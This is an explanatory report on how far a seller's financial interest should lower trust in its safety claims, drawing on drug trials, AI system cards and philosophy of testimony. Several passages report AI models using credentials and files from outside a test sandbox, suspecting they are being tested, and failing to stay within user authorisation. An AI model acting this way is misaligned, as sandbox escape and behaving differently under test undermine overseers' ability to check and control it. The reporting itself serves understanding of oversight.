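# Whether an Arguer's Financial Interest Should Lower Trust in Their Own Safety Claims

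## The problem of safety evidence supplied by the seller

Companies that sell drugs, medical devices and AI systems also produce much of the evidence that these products are safe. Readers know that the company earns money if they believe its evidence. Some people think this financial interest is reason enough for distrust, while others think that who paid for a result has no bearing on whether it is sound. Medical writers began to argue seriously about this in the 1980s, and people now have the same argument about the reports that AI companies publish on their own models. In this report, a safety claim is a statement that a product's risks are absent, small or adequately controlled, and the developer is the organisation that makes the product and gains if others judge it safe.

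Suppose a company has developed a pill for high blood pressure. Its scientists design a trial, and it pays hospitals to enrol patients, half of whom get the pill and half a placebo. The company keeps the database, and its statisticians analyse the results and help write the journal article, which concludes that serious side effects were no more common with the pill than with the placebo. This arrangement is common. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* reports industry funding in 40% of clinical trials and 69% of drug trials.

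Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, assesses whether the model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It uses two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones, and concludes that Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic, which sells Opus 5.5, wrote the policy behind these evaluations, ran them, and decided which weaknesses were disqualifying.

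A system card is a document in which an AI developer reports its tests of a model and its judgment of the model's risks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, collects its cards on a page called *Deployment safety*, where it says they cover how its models perform in evaluations, the risks it measures and the steps it takes to improve. The contents vary. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, followed by chapters on safeguards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update to an earlier card, covers more everyday matters, including false statements, answers to health questions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Some cards also cover protections outside the model. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for example, describes limits on network access as well as safety training.

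### Why readers depend on the seller

Outsiders could in principle run all these tests themselves, but usually the seller has the access, money and skill to do so and outsiders lack at least one of the three.

Limited access is the main obstacle to checking AI developers' safety claims. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its newest model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also drew on monitoring during training and transcripts of internal use, which the public cannot inspect. Three outside bodies, including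 the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model before release, but outsiders can do that only if the developer gives them access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers usually grant such access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

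The 69% figure suggests that money is the larger obstacle with drugs, but skill can be scarce in either field. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) considers a scientist who discovered a promising treatment and holds the patent on it. He allows that involving this scientist in designing the trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results.

Ignoring the seller's evidence therefore means losing a lot of information. A doctor who ignored every industry-funded trial would lose more than two thirds of all drug trials, and probably most of what is known about the newest drugs. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) identifies new medicines and devices as the main benefit of cooperation between researchers and industry. But accepting the evidence as it stands is also risky. Brundage and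 colleagues observe that outsiders working from published material usually cannot establish the exact conditions of a test or find out whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

Knowing that an author has a financial interest does not settle how much to trust the author's safety claims. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told The Carlat Report about a piece in his journal that judged the risk of taking diet pills to be smaller than the risk of staying obese. One author turned out to be a consultant to the company that made the diet pill Redux. The press attacked the journal, which had not known. But Kassirer also said that even when a reader knows that an author has a financial conflict, "you don't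 know how to interpret it".

### What a conflict of interest is

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a professional's judgment or conduct regarding a primary interest "will be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, produced this definition in 2009, and it is still in use.

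The committee drew on the distinction between primary and secondary interests in Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity. Thompson's examples, quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), are a patient's welfare and the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, typically money, though promotion or fame also counts. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate. A researcher may want to be paid, and this is objectionable only when pay outweighs the science in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and the committee did not claim that money corrupts more.

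In 1993 Thompson wrote of conditions in which judgment "tends to be unduly influenced", which could be read as a description of the people concerned. The 2009 committee changed the wording slightly and wrote only of a risk. On this definition, a person has a conflict of interest whether or not the money has affected them, and pointing it out is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Once a gift or a stock option has actually distorted someone's judgment, Thompson no longer calls it simply a conflict of interest but a different offence, possibly negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery.

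Both definitions were written for doctors and researchers, and a company differs somewhat from both. Nobody expects a drug maker to be indifferent to its revenue. But when a company publishes a judgment about safety and invites others to rely on it, the purpose of that judgment is safety, and revenue is secondary. Hróbjartsson and his colleagues take a similar view in their tool for reviewers of medical trials, which treats commercial funders and their employees as generally having important conflicts of interest.

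The Institute of Medicine committee gave several answers to a common reply from people accused of a conflict of interest, that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. Many of the people a decision affects cannot judge whether it was right, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm. Many decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on each side, so a reader has to rely on the good faith of whoever made the choice. Investigating that person's motives would be intrusive and would rarely produce a clear answer. These are good answers for a patient or a member of the public, but they have less force for an expert who has the full data and time to reanalyse it.

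Conflicts also come in degrees. Thompson measures their severity by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the size of the gain, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the person's discretion. The harm depends partly on how far the consequences spread. Treatment guidelines worried the National Academies committee because a guideline that favours a sponsor's products can affect every patient whose doctor follows it. Independent review of the decision makes a conflict less serious.

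On this scale a developer that assesses its own product has a severe conflict, in large part because the assessment involves discretion. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described the alignment risk of the company's model Fable 5 (roughly, the risk that the model acts against its makers' intentions) as "very low". By September the company rated the risk of its newest models as "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Reporting a higher risk went against its commercial interest, which is to its credit. But the rating is a judgment by people at the company rather than a measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, describes the decisions about risk thresholds similarly. He writes that Anthropic's staff gather a lot of data "and then we vibe", though he adds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that most of the resulting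 decisions are good.

### Four responses to an interested claim

Take a doctor who thinks, before she reads anything, that the blood pressure pill is about as likely as not to be safe. Then she reads the company's favourable article. She can respond in four ways:

- **Accept it.** She becomes as confident as she would if people with no stake in the pill had written the same article.
- **Discount it.** She becomes more confident that the pill is safe, but by less than that.
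- **Set it aside.** She stays where she was, as if she had never seen the article.
- **Believe the opposite.** She becomes less confident than she was before reading.

Someone who says "I don't trust this report" may mean that they learned nothing from it, or that they now suspect the pill is dangerous. People often confuse the two, but the suspicion needs much stronger grounds. It makes sense only if the maker of a dangerous pill is more likely to produce a favourable report than the maker of a safe one.

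Developers sometimes publish bad news about their own products, which is a reason not to dismiss their reports routinely. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping within what users had authorised it to do. If bad test results can stop a company from releasing a model, its good results carry some information. How much is hard to tell from this case, because OpenAI was under unusual public scrutiny after months of reports about misbehaving AI agents.

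Experienced reviewers choose very different responses. Hróbjartsson contrasts two reviews of medical trials. In one, the reviewers rated all 131 trials, including the industry trials, at high risk of bias and the quality of the evidence as very low. In the other, on antidepressants, the reviewers found no substantial difference linked to industry funding, though they had few non-industry trials for comparison. They rated the evidence for most comparisons as moderate.

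A reader can also accept some claims in a document and reject others. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 and tentatively agreed that its misalignment risk was low. He rejected the company's decision on another threshold, which concerned AI speeding up AI research, because METR, an outside testing organisation, had estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, but Mowshowitz thought the two were close enough in ability for the comparison to hold. Whether or not he was right about that, he answered the claim with evidence and did not need to mention the company's motives.

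### Lying, bias and selective reporting

A safety report can mislead without containing a lie. Lying means stating something one believes is false, as a drug company's staff would do if they knowingly recorded a heart attack as flu.

Unconscious bias affects people who believe what they write. A trial doctor who hopes that a pill works may attribute patients' dizziness to hot weather rather than the pill a little too often. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes the same effect in how researchers choose an experimental approach, enrol patients, read measurements and select statistical methods. On this account, the bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct because the people affected do not know that their behaviour has changed. The Institute of Medicine committee cites research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions.

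Selective reporting means publishing some tests, outcomes or analyses and withholding others because of what they showed. If a company ran four trials and published only the two that went well, a reader could check both articles line by line and find nothing false. People may select results to deceive, or they may sincerely persuade themselves that the unfavorable trials were badly run, so selective reporting overlaps with both lying and bias.

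The distinction affects what a reader should look for. Original records can expose a lie. Having someone with no stake redo the doubtful judgments helps against bias. Comparing the tests the company planned with the tests it published reveals selective reporting. Some mistakes have nothing to do with money. For example, OpenAI notes in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card that it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier test wrongly.

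### Testimony, argument and evidence

Evidence is any observation that bears on a claim, such as the number of patients who fell ill. An argument gives reasons for a conclusion, and a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from those reasons without knowing who made the argument. Testimony is a statement that others are asked to believe on the speaker's word.

System cards contain evidence, testimony and argument, often in one paragraph. The 3.1% figure from Anthropic's sandbox test is evidence about how Mythos 5.2 behaves, but the public has only Anthropic's word for it, which makes it testimony too. The step from behaviour in a test to behaviour in ordinary use is an argument, and Anthropic itself supplies an objection to it. The model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its conduct outside tests harder to predict.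 A reader can weigh that objection without trusting Anthropic, but has to trust Anthropic for the 3.1% figure, so the company's financial interest bears directly on that figure.

An assessment of an interested safety claim can therefore go in this order:

1. State the exact claim, and name who gains if people believe it.
2. Separate the arguments from the testimony, and judge the arguments on their merits. Pointing to the speaker's interests (an ad hominem reply) does not refute them.
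3. For the testimony, ask what grounds there are to think the developer competent and honest on this subject.
4. Work out which way the money pulls, since a false reassurance can also cost a company dearly.
5. Find out how far the results of similar sellers have differed from those of other investigators.
6. Go through the study stage by stage and look for places where the interest could have acted.
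7. Decide how far to lower confidence, starting from how probable the claim was before the report appeared.
8. Check for over-reaction and under-reaction, for example counting the same weakness twice.
9. Find out whether an independent party has checked the claim, and who paid for the check.

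## What a motive can and cannot show about an argument

The doctor reading about the blood pressure pill knows that the company earns money if she believes its article. If she replies by pointing that out, she is making a circumstantial ad hominem, which answers a claim or argument by pointing to the speaker's circumstances or interests. Logic textbooks usually list this as a fallacy, but courts and journal editors routinely ask about people's interests. Whether her reply is any good depends on what she concludes from the company's interest.

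### Three conclusions from the same premise

A critic who points out that a company profits if people think its pill is safe might conclude that the pill is dangerous, that the company's argument is bad, or that nobody should accept the pill's safety on the company's word alone.

A drug maker's profit motive does not show that its pill is dangerous, because the maker of a safe pill wants people to think it safe just as much as the maker of a dangerous one does. Jason (2011), in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?*, makes the point with a greedy used-car salesman, noting that even a liar does not usually lie when the truth will get him what he wants. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, adds that "unreliable" does not mean "reliably false". To infer that a claim is false from who made it, a critic would need to know that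 most of what the speaker says on the subject is false, and a profit motive alone does not show that.

An arguer's motive also does not show that the argument is bad. Bowell and Kingsbury (2013), in *Virtue and Argument*, imagine the head of a brewing company arguing against a higher legal drinking age. He obviously has a stake in the outcome, but they think his listeners should judge his argument on its merits. A doctor with no shares in the brewery could give the same argument, and its premises would support the conclusion equally well.

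The advice not to accept the claim on the company's word alone is different, and often right. On Bondy's account, people can normally presume that what others tell them is true, because people generally cooperate and nobody could get much done without relying on what others say. The company's statement that it recorded every side effect is therefore some evidence that it did, but such evidence can be defeated. A later paper, *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2016), describes a case in which the audience may reasonably stay sceptical because the speaker has a vested interest in the conclusion and the audience knows nothing else that bears on the premises. Both conditions matter, so if the doctor has already seen a regulator's own analysis of the patient records that agrees with the company's, the company's motive gives her little reason to doubt the figures.

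In philosophy, a defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For the belief that a pill is safe, hospital records showing that patients who take it keep having strokes would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater removes or weakens the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, learning that a thermometer was broken undercuts a belief based on its reading. A profit motive can undercut a claim in this way, but it is not a reason to think the claim is false. Heather Battaly, a philosopher whom Bondy quotes, similarly holds that a legitimate ad hominem concludes only that we should not believe a speaker solely on the speaker's say-so.

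Undercutting removes one reason to believe a claim but leaves any other reasons intact. *What Could Virtue Contribute To Argumentation?* (2014) discusses a scene from the film *Thank You for Smoking* in which a schoolchild tells a tobacco lobbyist that her mother says smoking kills. He asks whether her mother is a doctor or a scientific researcher, and when she says no, he tells her that her mother is hardly a credible expert. His questions are fair by the usual standards of informal logic. But smoking does kill, he surely knows about the better evidence, and the child will probably leave thinking that it doesn't. A critic who exposes a drug company's motive without considering the other evidence for its claims can mislead people in much the same way.

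### Whether there is a fallacy at all

Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* gives the standard textbook account. Someone commits the circumstantial fallacy by attacking a position on the grounds that a person who holds it has a vested interest, for example by refusing to be convinced about the military budget because the speaker works in a munitions factory. The mistake is tempting because we rightly worry about conflicts of interest in judges, journalists and politicians, whose decisions affect us. But "arguments are not decisions". The munitions worker only offers an argument, and the listener decides whether to accept it, so on this account only the listener's own conflicts of interest are worth worrying about.

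This works well enough for the munitions worker, whose reasons anybody can weigh. It works less well for a safety report, which depends on decisions the developer has already made, usually out of readers' sight. These include how long to follow the patients and what to count as a side effect.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. He uses Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs with some frequency in real arguments and is characteristically deceptive. He accepts that treating bias as proof that a position is wrong would be a mistake, but he thinks textbook authors attribute this mistake to people who did not make it.

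One of Hitchcock's examples comes from the letters page of *The Globe and Mail* in 2006. An executive of the Fur Council of Canada had attacked Brigitte Bardot's fitness to lecture Canadians about compassion towards seals. Another reader replied, with heavy irony, that one would never accuse the executive of defending the hunt to protect his industry's profits. Hitchcock reads this as an attack on the executive's standing, much like the executive's own attack on Bardot. The letter writer never claimed that the executive had his facts about Bardot wrong, and opposed the seal hunt on other grounds.

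Hitchcock's other example supports him less well. A speaker on climate change showed a slide saying that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all criticisms of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, he said that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth. After Hitchcock suggested by email that such remarks usually serve as a warning to scrutinise an argument carefully, the speaker replied that this was exactly his point. He may have meant that all along, or he may have preferred it to his first answer. A few examples like these cannot show how often people make the mistake. But anyone assessing a safety claim needs to avoid it however common it is, so this section does not need to settle whether it deserves a name.

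### Walton's questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote a 1998 book on ad hominem arguments, thought that the same form of argument can be reasonable in one setting and fallacious in another. He catalogued everyday patterns of reasoning that hold only provisionally, which he called argumentation schemes. Godden and Walton (2007) explain that a successful argument of this kind creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects. Each scheme comes with critical questions, and the presumption lasts only while those questions have good answers.

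In Walton's argument from bias, the premise is that the speaker is biased and the conclusion is that the speaker's argument deserves less credit than it otherwise would. His questions, put in terms of the pill, are roughly these:

- **What is the evidence of bias?** A financial interest creates a risk of bias, so a critic who has found out only who paid for the trial has not yet answered this.
- **What kind of exchange is it?** Everyone expects an advertisement to be one-sided. A journal article is supposed to report what the trial found, good or bad, so bias does more damage there.
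- **Is the bias relevant to this argument?** The company's stake in the pill hardly bears on its description of how a blood pressure cuff works.
- **Does the critic want readers to reject the argument, or to give it less weight?** Rejecting it outright needs much more support, especially if there is other evidence for the conclusion.

These are good questions, and a reader who asks the last one will catch most of the abuses. But a reader can't use them to work out how much less credit to give. Lumer criticizes Walton's approach more broadly. He admires how close it stays to real arguments, but thinks Walton never developed the schemes systematically enough to lead people to true beliefs, and that many of them are fallacious by that standard.

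### Whether facts about a person can count against an argument

Bowell and Kingsbury accept that facts about a person can be a good reason to doubt what the person says. Anyone who gives an argument also asserts its premises, so the speaker's honesty matters whenever the audience accepts those premises purely on the speaker's word. But they deny that such facts are ever relevant to how well the premises support the conclusion.

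Bowell and Kingsbury's hardest case is about a New Zealander called Tom. Somebody argues that Tom is probably not fluent in German, because only 2% of New Zealanders are. This looks like a good argument until it turns out that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany. Both premises are still true, but the speaker may have left out Tom's job on purpose, so it seems to matter whether the speaker had an interest in the listener believing the conclusion. Bowell and Kingsbury answer that the argument can be read as having an unstated premise, that nothing unusual about Tom bears on whether he speaks German. On that reading, the speaker's interest is a reason to doubt the unstated premise but does not affect the argument's structure.

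Aberdein (2014) replies in *In Defence of Virtue* that working out what an argument leaves unsaid is part of appraising it, so Tom's case counts against them. He adds an example from British politics. In 2013, a Twitter account using the name of a veteran Labour politician posted a complaint that 18 of the 29 cabinet ministers were millionaires and would get a £42,000 tax cut the next day. The ministers were millionaires in the ordinary sense, owning at least a million pounds, but the tax cut was for people earning a million pounds a year, whom the Labour Party had taken to calling "millionaires". Aberdein argues that a reader who knows who is speaking will spot the trick more easily, and that pointing it out is a legitimate criticism of the arguer.

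Aberdein is right that it helps to know the source. But the tweet is flawed because a word changes its meaning halfway through, and a reader who had never heard of the Labour Party could find that out with a dictionary and a tax table. Knowing about the speaker helped to locate the flaw but was not part of it. Aberdein gives a similar example, a list of warning signs that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published for deciding whether a claimed mathematical breakthrough is worth reading. Aaronson himself said that a paper can show some of these signs and still be correct.

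Part of the disagreement is over words. Aberdein uses "undercut" to mean showing that a conclusion does not follow from its premises, while Bondy uses it to mean removing any of an argument's support, including the speaker's word for a premise. All of them accept that a speaker's failings can be a reason not to take a premise on trust. The rest of the dispute continues. *On the Virtue-theoretic Approach to Argument Appraisal* (McKeon, 2024) still lists two main criticisms of judging arguments by the arguer, and one is Bowell and Kingsbury's objection that an argument's strength is conceptually independent of who makes it.

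Aberdein's rule is that an ad hominem is legitimate when it draws attention to a vice in how someone argues, such as dogmatism, and he includes conflicts of interest among the legitimate targets. They fit the rule awkwardly, because an honest, careful statistician who works for a drug company has a conflict of interest but no vice. Bondy's account explains this case more easily. He is an evidentialist, meaning he thinks beliefs are justified by the evidence for them. On his view, a conflict of interest matters if it is evidence that the speaker's word is less reliable than usual, and it need not reflect badly on anyone's character. Bondy also points out that good arguers sometimes give bad arguments, and vice versa, and that we need to know what a good argument is before we can say which habits make a good arguer.

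### When there is no time to check

Christopher Johnson's *Reconsidering the ad hominem* (2009) makes a more practical case for judging the arguer. Johnson argues that the usual dismissal of ad hominem arguments overestimates people's intellectual capacities, since they often have to decide without the time or skill to investigate. If two scientists with equally good credentials give a policymaker conflicting advice and the facts do not settle it, Johnson thinks it can be reasonable to look at what sort of thinkers they are. He also allows moral character, and even an interest in fine wine, to count as indirect signs of intellectual virtue. Jason, whose earlier work Johnson had criticised, quotes him at length and replies.

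Jason has some fun with the wine. He makes four objections to the whole approach:

- A person's virtues can conflict, so that a brilliant doctor may also be greedy, and Johnson does not say which should win.
- The theory is vague about how much time pressure justifies turning to character.
- It confuses testifying with arguing. Someone who gives up on the reasons and asks whether to trust the speaker is no longer evaluating an argument but "only deciding whether to accept his or her testimony".
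- It defeats its own purpose, because people who are allowed to look at character whenever they feel busy will get lazier about evidence and quicker to dismiss arguments they dislike.

Jason advises the policymaker to call more experts. He cites the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, who found that averaging three to six opinions captures most of the benefit of asking many more people, partly because experts tend to share sources. Shared sources also limit how much this advice helps with a new drug. Six cardiologists who have all read the same company's article can catch a mistake in its reasoning, but they can't tell whether the company left out a trial.

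Jason also separates testimony from argument too sharply. He describes Sue, who owns a highway construction firm and argues for a new freeway by saying it will greatly reduce congestion. He says that her motive is irrelevant and that we should evaluate her reasons. That is good advice if the city has published its own traffic forecast. But if the only forecast comes from Sue's firm, we are taking her reason on her word, and her interest matters again. Jason recognizes this in his example of a used-car salesman, where he would ignore "Believe me, pal, this is the car for you!" but look into the mileage and the book value, which he can check for himself.

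### The Pioneer Fund

The Pioneer Fund, an American foundation set up in 1937, has paid for research into racial differences. Critics have objected to the research because of the fund's political aims, and scientists who took its money have replied that they are interested only in scientific questions. The suspect motive is the funder's politics more than anyone's profit, but the same logic applies to financial interests.

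One line of criticism uses Walton's theory that each kind of exchange has its own purpose. An inquiry aims to establish facts, for example, and a political debate aims to win people over to a policy. Walton called it an illicit dialectical shift when a speaker moves from one kind to another without admitting it. Critics accuse the Pioneer scientists of doing this when they claim to stand outside politics, because people argue about race research as part of a political dispute in which the scientists' funder takes a side.

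If the charge is fair, it is a reason not to take the scientists' word that politics played no part in their work, and to look hard at which questions they asked and which data they used, since the funder's preferences could have influenced both. But the charge does not show that any measurement is wrong, and people who think the findings are false have to show that from the data and methods. The scientists also cannot defend their findings just by calling the criticism ad hominem. That reply answers someone who says the findings must be false because of who paid, but not someone who asks how they chose their data.

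### Replies that persuade after people see through them

Bondy describes a 2013 argument by Audrey Yap that a bad ad hominem often keeps working after somebody points out what is wrong with it. Her example comes from a book by Walton and John Woods, in which someone dismisses a woman called Sue on the ground that women are no good at reasoning. Woods and Walton thought the insult too obviously irrelevant to deceive anyone. Yap replies that it can hurt Sue even if nobody accepts it, because it reminds the audience of an old expectation that they can ignore what women say. People may then feel vaguely dissatisfied with Sue's argument and look for someone else to confirm it.

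Bondy thinks the same thing happens with prejudice in a speaker's favour, such as the extra trust people give a well-dressed man behind a podium. He compares both to the psychological finding that people dislike drinking sugar water from a glass labelled "poison" even when they put the label there themselves, at random.

Yap was writing about prejudice against social groups, and Bondy suggested the comparison with poison labels to explain its cause. Neither shows that "industry-funded" affects readers in the same way. But a reader who has checked a company's reasoning and found it sound could plausibly still feel that something is wrong with it. Readers can guard against this by judging the reasoning before looking up who paid for it.

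Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, observes that when someone personally attacks an opponent in front of an audience, its members learn how they will be treated if they take the opponent's side. Some of them then keep quiet, which makes the attacker's view look unopposed. If every researcher who defends a company's result gets called a shill, some good defences will probably never appear.

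### Sorting the premises of a safety argument

When assessing a safety argument, it is useful to separate the premises a reader can check from those that rest on the developer's word.

Suppose the company's trial gave the pill to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000 for a year. Serious side effects occurred in 31 patients on the pill and 29 on the placebo, and the company concludes that the pill causes no more of them than the placebo does. The doctor might set out the argument like this:

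| Premise | Can the doctor check it? | Does the company's motive bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 patients in 1,000 | Yes, by calculation | No |
| Drugs of this type usually show their serious side effects within a year | Yes, from research on older drugs by people with no stake in this one | No |
| The figures were 31 and 29 | No, the company holds the records | Yes |
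| The trial doctors asked about side effects at every visit | No | Yes |
| The company has no other trial of the pill with a worse result (unstated) | Not from the article | Yes |

The motive bears only on the last three. If a university group with no stake in the pill had published the same article, the calculation and the research on older drugs would be the same. But the doctor would have better grounds for believing that the investigators had looked hard for side effects and left nothing out, because she would know of no reason for them to do otherwise. The unstated premise in the last row is like the one about Tom the ambassador, since the company may have left something out.

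Judging the checkable part on its merits can also reveal an objection unrelated to money. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 fewer serious side effects per 1,000 patients on the pill to about 17 more. So the trial is too small to show that the pill causes no extra harm, even if every figure in it is correct. A doctor who dismissed the article because of who paid for it would have missed this objection, which is a much better answer to the company than pointing to its motive.

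Whether a premise rests on the arguer's word depends on the reader. A regulator with the patient records can check the figures of 31 and 29, while a patient may have to take even the calculation on trust. Bondy argues more generally that whether an argument is good depends partly on what evidence its audience has, against Bowell and Kingsbury, who treat a good argument as good wherever it is used. A developer can also publish the records behind a premise so that readers can check it instead of relying on the developer's word.

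Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 5.5's weaknesses keep it below CB-2, the level for help with new chemical or biological weapons, and this argument divides in the same way. Anyone can ask whether those weaknesses would stop a determined person from getting useful help. Outsiders can look for some of the weaknesses in the released model, though its refusals to discuss weapons may get in the way. But the public has only Anthropic's word that its testers pushed the model hard enough to find its limits, and that no unpublished test gave a different result.

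## When an interested speaker's word justifies belief

The doctor can check the arithmetic in the company's article, but she has only the company's word for the side-effect numbers. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe something on another person's word. Some think the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, while others think the hearer may trust the speaker unless there is a reason not to. A financial interest matters on both views, but in different ways.

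### Needing a reason to trust

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. People mostly remember things well, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught lying. Because trust rests on experience, it should vary with our experience of each kind of report. Hume wrote that we become suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, hesitate or protest too much, or "have an interest in what they affirm". He thought such things could weaken testimony or destroy its force altogether.

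Philosophers call Hume's view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to trust in perception, memory and inference. Nick Leonard's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, distinguishes two versions. Global reductionists ask for evidence that people's reports are reliable in general. But nobody has time to check enough reports, and "testimony" covers very different things. Your friends, for example, are probably reliable about what music they like and less reliable about politics. Local reductionists, including the British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, ask instead for reasons to think this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

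On the local version, the company's interest takes away a reason the doctor would normally rely on. She knows from experience that people with nothing to gain usually report figures honestly, but that tells her little about people who stand to make a lot of money. She needs reasons that apply to drug companies, and she may have some, for example that regulators inspect trial records and that falsifying them is a crime.

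But she learned nearly all of this from other people, and strict reductionists say that her reasons for trusting a speaker cannot ultimately rest on testimony. By that standard she could hardly believe a university group either, since she has never checked its work. So the strict view is too demanding to explain why the company in particular deserves less trust. A more relaxed version, which lets her use what she has learned from others, explains it better.

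### Trusting unless something counts against it

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity*, a modern paper building on his ideas, treats the disposition to believe as a default rule to accept what others assert. Children follow it without limit, and adults gradually learn when to override it. Reid's successors, the non-reductionists, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has an unanswered reason for doubt, called a defeater. This fits everyday cases such as asking a stranger in a foreign city for directions to your hotel. It seems reasonable to believe the answer, although you know almost nothing about the stranger.

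Opponents reply that the rule makes people gullible, since it would let them believe an anonymous blogger merely because they knew nothing against him. Some non-reductionists therefore add that the hearer must watch for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the speaker or the claim.

A defeater can be a doubt that the hearer should have but doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes psychological defeaters, which are beliefs or doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are ones she ought to have, given her evidence. A doctor who skips the funding statement at the end of an article may have no doubts about the article, but she has a normative defeater if the statement gives her good reason for doubt. The readers of the diet-pill article in Kassirer's journal had no such defeater, because even the journal didn't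 know about the author's consultancy.

A financial interest is a defeater only if there is a realistic chance that it changed what the speaker said. A baker who tells you that her shop is open until six makes money if you come, but you would be silly to doubt her, because she would gain nothing from a wasted trip and you would soon find out if the shop was closed. The company's interest does give the doctor a defeater, because the company could gain a great deal by understating the pill's side effects, it made many decisions that readers cannot see, and they may not discover a mistake for years.

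Reid gives a similar rule in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, where he says that in deciding whether to believe a single witness, "we consider the motives a man might have to falsify". If there is no sign of such a motive, he thinks the testimony carries weight whatever the witness's moral character. Reid and Hume therefore give nearly the same advice about an openly interested speaker. They differ when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker, because only Reid then lets her believe what she is told. But once the doctor knows that the company has a serious interest, Reid's presumption no longer justifies believing its figures, and she needs positive reasons on his view too. A regulator's check of the patient records would be one, because it answers the doubt that the interest raised.

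Hidden interests are harder to deal with. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg imagines that Wilma's reliable friend Fred tells her Barney has spent all day at a conference. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he has ulterior motives and makes it up, but it happens to be true. Wilma is equally careful both times, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first version. Goldberg concludes that whether testimony justifies a belief depends partly on the speaker. Others would say that Wilma's belief is equally justified in both versions because she had the same evidence. On either view, a doctor who is misled because a payment was not disclosed has done nothing wrong, and reading more carefully would not have helped her.

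### Choosing between experts

Suppose an outside cardiologist now writes that the pill is dangerous, and the company's chief scientist replies that it is safe. A patient can't judge the science. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in this situation:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
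2. whether other experts agree with one side
3. what people who can judge expertise say about the experts, including through degrees and professional honours
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

The patient can use the arguments even if she cannot follow all of them. She can notice if the cardiologist asks why the trial lasted only a year and the chief scientist never answers. This is weak evidence, though, since a quick and confident answer may show only that someone debates well. Counting experts also helps less than it seems to. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add no evidence if they would agree with him whatever he said.

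Track records are more useful when the expert has made claims that anyone can eventually check. In Goldman's example, a novice can't predict an eclipse but can see whether one happens on the predicted day. The patient could look up whether regulators later withdrew any of the company's drugs or added serious warnings to them. That evidence takes years to appear, and a clean record may just mean that nobody looked very hard.

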